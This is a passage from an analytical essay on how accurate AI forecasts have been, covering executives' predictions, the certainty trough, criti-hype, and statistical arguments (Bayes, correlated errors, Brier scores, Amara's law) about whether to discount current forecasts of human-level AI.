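Altman also wrote in his January 2025 essay that he believed "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025 and materially change how much companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. But the first part is hard to score because Altman didn't define what it would mean for software to join a workforce. Coding agents such as Claude Code were doing paid work by the end of 2025, but there was much less evidence that agents had changed the output of ordinary companies.

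By late 2026 the forecast looked considerably better, at least for programming. In the JetBrains survey, 90% of developers said they used coding agents every week, and Anthropic's programmers were adding several times as much code as before. Altman, like Amodei, was probably about a year early on output. His "may" also protected him, since it fits either outcome. If the forecast had failed, his Brier penalty would have been 0.64 had he said 80%, but only 0.09 had he said 30%. Because he gave no number, some readers can take the forecast as a firm promise and others as a guess, and both can feel that they understood him.

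### Do the people who build AI doubt it more?

MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, found in *The Certainty Trough* that the people most certain about a technology are those who use or promote it without building it. Its makers often have doubts because they have seen how many things can go wrong. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies have doubts for other reasons, which may be moral or political. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, users and promoters fall in a dip between these two groups, called the "certainty trough".

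Brown and Michael studied expectations by interviewing people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. Scientists close to the research were the most aware of its uncertainties, yet some made strong promises in public when they needed investment. Brown and Michael attribute this to the same person having two roles, as a researcher who produces the knowledge and doubts it, and as an entrepreneur who uses it to raise money.

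AI fits the pattern in some ways. In 2025, company leaders expected faster progress than most experts did, and the public usually expected the least progress. These leaders promote AI and mostly no longer build it. Anyone who leads a laboratory and raises money for it has both roles that Brown and Michael describe.

However, Cherny builds Claude Code, and he made a stronger claim than his company did. LEAP also found little difference between its industry members and other experts. The makers of AI may have less of the inside knowledge that made missile engineers cautious. Amodei said that developers "grow" models more than they build them and can't be sure what a model can do until a million people have used it. If so, a hospital or a software company may discover a model's faults before its makers do. Similarly, Myanna Lahsen found that climate modelers were sometimes worse at seeing their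 models' shortcomings than some of the people who used them.

Confident promoters were often closer to the truth about AI in the 2020s than most experts and members of the public, who expected too little of it. The people with the most doubts are therefore not necessarily the most accurate.

### Critics can spread hype too

People who warn about a technology sometimes accept its promoters' claims about what it can do, but predict harm instead of benefit. The historian Lee Vinsel named this "criti-hype" in 2021. If a company boasts that its software can read people's emotions, a critic may write that this will end privacy without asking whether the software works, and so advertise the product. Thais, citing Vinsel, writes that critics as well as developers describe AI in magical or superhuman terms.

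Amodei's forecast spread partly this way. Fortune presented it as a prediction that could "kill thousands of jobs", though it also said that people disagreed about the timing. Readers who feared for their jobs and investors who hoped to cut their wage bills could both come away believing the same timetable.

Companies can also issue the warning themselves. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its 80% figure in a paper about AI that improves itself, in which it also called for a way to pause development worldwide. The figure might both attract customers and frighten legislators, but that doesn't make the warning insincere. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its first model by about six months over safety concerns, just before ChatGPT came out, and thinks the delay had real commercial costs.

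Calling a warning criti-hype is fair only if the underlying claim is inflated. A programmer who worried in March 2025 that AI would soon write most of her code was early, but the JetBrains figure had reached almost half by the following summer. Sceptics have incentives too. Confidently calling AI a fad can win readers and speaking invitations, and someone known for saying so has a reason to play down the next success. The Redwood Research essay fits neither stereotype. Its author gives about a 20% chance that AI systems will take over the world within ten years, yet argues that Amodei's forecast was too early and that he should have admitted it.

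### How much do incentives explain?

Incentives don't seem to be the main cause of over-optimism, because the people with the most to gain have not consistently made the worst forecasts. Many of them did forecast badly in the 1960s and in the self-driving car industry. But company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress were only slightly too early on the whole, while superforecasters, who had little at stake except their accuracy, underestimated it.

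People have also expected too much of AI even when they had a reason to be accurate. The outside experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial are one example. Similarly, the psychology students who were late with their theses had no financial reason to be optimistic about when they would finish.

Incentives and beliefs are also hard to separate, because company leaders, like AGI researchers, chose a field they already had high hopes for. Amodei says he and Anthropic's other founders believed in rapid progress before they had a company to promote.

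Incentives are easier to detect in statements about the present than in forecasts. An honest person can easily be wrong about what AI will do in six months, but the head of a company can find out how much of its code AI writes today. When Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true", he was wrong about the present. Redwood Research thinks he had only a vague idea of how much code AI was writing and described it in a flattering way. It recommends giving more weight to Anthropic's precise published figures than to his remarks in interviews.

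## If AI was overhyped before, should today's forecasts be discounted?

Many people distrust forecasts of human-level AI because earlier ones failed. Muehlhauser studied the history partly to find out whether they are right to. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Past forecasters expected human-level AI too early.
2. Today's forecasters are similar people with similar reasons.
3. So today's forecasters probably expect it too early as well.

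It is sensible to discount today's forecasts if earlier ones were repeatedly too optimistic, because new ones will probably be too optimistic as well. But the argument is weaker if the earlier errors were really one error counted several times, or if the technology has since become much better.

### How many separate failures were there?

Simon and Good named dates that were too early, but people remember a bold forecast that failed more readily than a cautious one. Writers on AI often quote Simon's "within twenty years", though Licklider published his "10 or 500" in the same year. In 1963 Shannon warned of the opposite mistake. He wrote that people extend the past along a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative".

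Published forecasts also tend to come from optimists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) tentatively estimates that voluntary statements give dates up to a decade earlier than surveys do, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish their forecasts. It also estimates that asking a group that chose the field out of optimism makes the dates about two decades earlier. Both effects could distort today's forecasts too, which is a reason to prefer a broad survey to a collection of essays by enthusiasts.

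Some cautious forecasters put dates on their predictions, though few sceptics of the 1960s left anything as easy to check. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was struck by the hype about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and on 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates running to 2050. He reviewed them four years later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022).

The 65 forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection aren't 65 separate pieces of evidence either. About 70% come from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who read and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

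*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, 65 forecasts would be worth about three. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but most of the hype about human-level AI came in the field's first two decades, so the record looks more like one generation's big mistake than one that every generation repeats.

### Do today's forecasters have better reasons?

Some of today's forecasters resemble the early ones, since they build AI and chose the field because they had high hopes for it. Others, such as superforecasters, became known for forecasting world politics, but in 2026 their predicted dates for AGI were close to the experts'.

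The reasons behind AI forecasts have changed more than the people making them. In 1957 Simon could draw on only a handful of programs. Sarma and colleagues list several trends that forecasters can now measure, including the computing power used to train AI, the money invested in it and "scaling laws", which relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. These laws have held while computing power grew by several orders of magnitude. Many recent forecasts of AI capabilities have also done well by simply extending trends.

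Forecasts based on measured trends can still be wrong. Moravec and Waltz were already extrapolating computer power in the 1970s and 1980s, but a trend in computing power doesn't show what computers will be able to do. METR's time horizons are better in this respect because they measure finished tasks. Extending them to human-level AI still requires assuming that the trend will continue and that it leads to general intelligence, and Sarma and colleagues report that experts disagree about both. The trend could slow, for example, if developers use up the supply of good public text written by people, which may happen between 2026 and 2032. It is unclear how far text written by AI can replace it.

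At least some of today's forecasters revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), three *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates for a "superhuman coder" later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again at the start of 2026. These changes show how uncertain the forecasters are, but they would be much less useful if they never revised their forecasts.

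### What is a repeated forecast worth?

Suppose AI researchers keep saying that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years. Bayes' rule applies to this forecast as it does to Deep Blue's chess victory. A reader multiplies their prior odds that the forecast is right by the chance that researchers would make it if it were right, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were wrong.

Take a reader whose other evidence gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, which is odds of 1 to 4.

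| They say it when it is true | They say it when it is false | Odds multiplied by | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% of the time | 1 | 20% |
| 80% of the time | 40% of the time | 2 | 33% |
| 40% of the time | 80% of the time | ½ | 11% |

If the researchers make the claim equally often whether it is true or false, their statement carries no information, and the reader should stay at 20%. If they make it twice as often when it is true, her odds rise to 2 to 4 and her estimate to 33%, even though they still make the claim in 40% of the cases where it is false.

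A sceptic who hears "within 20 years" and lowers her estimate to 11% is assuming that researchers are less likely to say AI is near when it is near than when it isn't. That is much stranger than assuming their forecasts are uninformative, which would only be a reason to ignore them and leave her estimate unchanged.

Past failures limit how much a new forecast should change a reader's estimate, because they help to show how often researchers say "within 20 years" when it is false. If they say it 80% of the time when it is false, then even if they always say it when it is true, hearing it should multiply the reader's odds by only 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raise her estimate from 20% to 24%. The failures may also show that human-level AI is harder to build than people thought, but her 20% should already reflect that, so she shouldn't count it again when she hears the new forecast.

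AI researchers don't always predict the same wait for human-level AI. The wait they expected fell sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts found only weak evidence that forecasts cluster around 20 years. Their forecasts therefore probably carry some information, but nobody can yet say how much, because human-level AI hasn't arrived.

### Which past cases count?

Psychologists recommend the outside view as a remedy for the planning fallacy. This means looking at how similar projects turned out and paying less attention to the details of your own. A student writing a thesis can easily find similar projects, but it is much less obvious what counts as similar to human-level AI.

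Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, so the correction to today's forecasts depends on which past cases are used. Simon expected a computer chess champion in ten years, and it took forty. Correcting a ten-year forecast made today by the same factor would move it to the 2060s. In December 2024, researchers expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a famous mathematics problem, and it took less than two. Applying that correction would shorten ten years to about eight months. Neither calculation is a serious forecast.

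Past forecasts about technology in general might be a fairer comparison. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Futurism's Track Record*, Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* found that most technological predictions are wrong, and that they are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. A forum comment is weak evidence, but better evidence is hard to find. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but many were too vague to judge, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

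Costs are easier to study. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies, many of whose costs had fallen exponentially, though at different rates. They treated each cost as following a steady trend with random shocks, which let them estimate how wrong a forecast was likely to be. In the simplest version of such a model, the shocks are independent and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost. If each shock has variance *σ*², a forecast *h* years ahead has an error with variance

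*σ*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The *h*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the variance is 1.2*σ*² one year ahead and 30*σ*² ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years. This is a reason to be much less certain about 2036 than about 2027, but not a reason to move a forecast earlier or later.

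Patrick Levermore judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) that AI had reached 10 of the survey's 32 milestones. The surveyed researchers' forecasts had implied about 9. He then tested a flat discount by calculating how the researchers would have scored if they had predicted every milestone later or earlier.

| Expected wait for every milestone | Brier score (lower is better) |
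|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26–0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As forecast | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26–0.27 |

Any of these corrections would have made the forecasts worse. The researchers also had some idea of the order in which abilities would arrive, because shuffling their dates among the milestones raised the score to 0.31. But the sample is small, and some judgements about whether a milestone had been reached were close. Levermore thought the true number reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

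A correction for past over-optimism can also be out of date by the time anyone has measured the bias. Prieto mentions a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI forecasting questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. Anyone who responded by forecasting later dates would have done so just before AI far exceeded expectations on the MATH benchmark.

### Too sure in both directions

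A forecaster who has often been wrong can change the predicted date or express more uncertainty about it. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked visitors to his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for the probability of an event in half of the questions, and in the rest for a range that the visitor was 90% sure would contain the answer.

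Carlini (2025) analysed the survey replies a few months later, when it was still too early to score them. For one question, people gave ranges for the percentage of contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. Half the group might be wrong on a single question through bad luck, but Carlini found the same overconfidence throughout the survey.

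The people who expected AGI and mass unemployment were too sure of themselves, and so were those who thought language models were a useless fad. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others thought AI would beat fewer than half of the contestants in programming competitions, when OpenAI's o1 model could probably already do better than that. But the two sides weren't always equally overconfident. People who thought training a model might cost tens of billions of dollars gave much wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay under one billion.

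Carlini's readers chose to take part, so they may not be typical. But a discount can't fix their overconfidence. Someone who expects human-level AI between 2033 and 2037, then reads about Simon and adds ten years to both dates, is still claiming to know the date to within a few years.

### Does AI follow Amara's law?

Amara's law says that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that colleagues placed it in the 1960s or 1970s. Licklider was already quoting a similar but more exact "modern maxim" in 1965, that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be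 done in five or ten.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) argues that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run effects because technologists think about the technology and forget the economy around it. In the short run, a product has to get past purchasing departments, old equipment and people's habits. VideaHealth, which makes software that finds cavities in X-rays, won over dentists with coloured overlays that they could show to reluctant patients. In the long run, many small changes by different firms add up. MP3 files made it easy to send music over the internet, but the industry first had to work out licences and payments. Two decades later, streaming had changed how people find and pay for music.

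Self-driving cars fit the first half of the law well. Ridley applied it to them around the time AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, predicting many reports of disappointment ten years later and cars suddenly appearing everywhere ten years after that. The disappointment came sooner than he expected, and the recovery may too, since Waymo's driverless taxis are already spreading to more American cities.

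Recent AI capabilities don't fit Licklider's version, because even forecasts for the next few months have often been too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a prediction about time horizons made in mid-January for the whole year already looked clearly too cautious by early March. Amara's version is about effects, which benchmark scores don't directly measure. The evidence on effects is mixed, since AI companies' revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected, while the wider economy changed about as slowly as they expected.

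It is too early to test the second half of the law on today's AI. The law is also hard to refute when nobody says how long the short run lasts, because its supporters can assign any disappointment to the short run and any success to the long run. If the law is true, it supports lowering forecasts of AI's effects over the next few years and raising those for later decades, rather than discounting them all.

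### Different corrections for different forecasts

The evidence supports a separate correction for each kind of forecast.

| Kind of forecast | Correction |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores in the next year or two | Start from the measured trend and don't assume it will slow down |
| Company leaders' dates for what AI will do | Add roughly six months to a year |
| Wide use where mistakes are dangerous | Move the date several years later |
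| Use of software that people can easily try and check | Make little or no change |
| Effects on national growth and jobs in the next few years | Make little or no change |
| Politics and culture | Allow for a much wider range of outcomes |
| Human-level AI | Widen the range in both directions |

The case for discounting forecasts about politics and culture rests mainly on one forecaster's record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they work, and AI agents. But he was mostly wrong about society, where he expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. It predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek,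 Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. Government decisions don't follow a steady trend that forecasters can extend.

A forecast that describes progress year by year is better judged by its own results than by Simon's. After grading *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress stayed at the slower pace they had measured for 2025, the scenario's rapid advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Within months the pace had picked up, so these estimates needed revising too.

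For human-level AI, the known forecasting errors run in both directions. Enthusiasts who volunteer a date may be a decade or two too early, while AI researchers' recent forecasts about mathematics were decades too late. Nobody knows which error is larger for a system that has to do nearly everything. Someone whose median forecast is 2047 has little reason to change it because of the over-optimistic forecasts of the 1960s, but should probably assign more probability to both the next five years and the end of the century.
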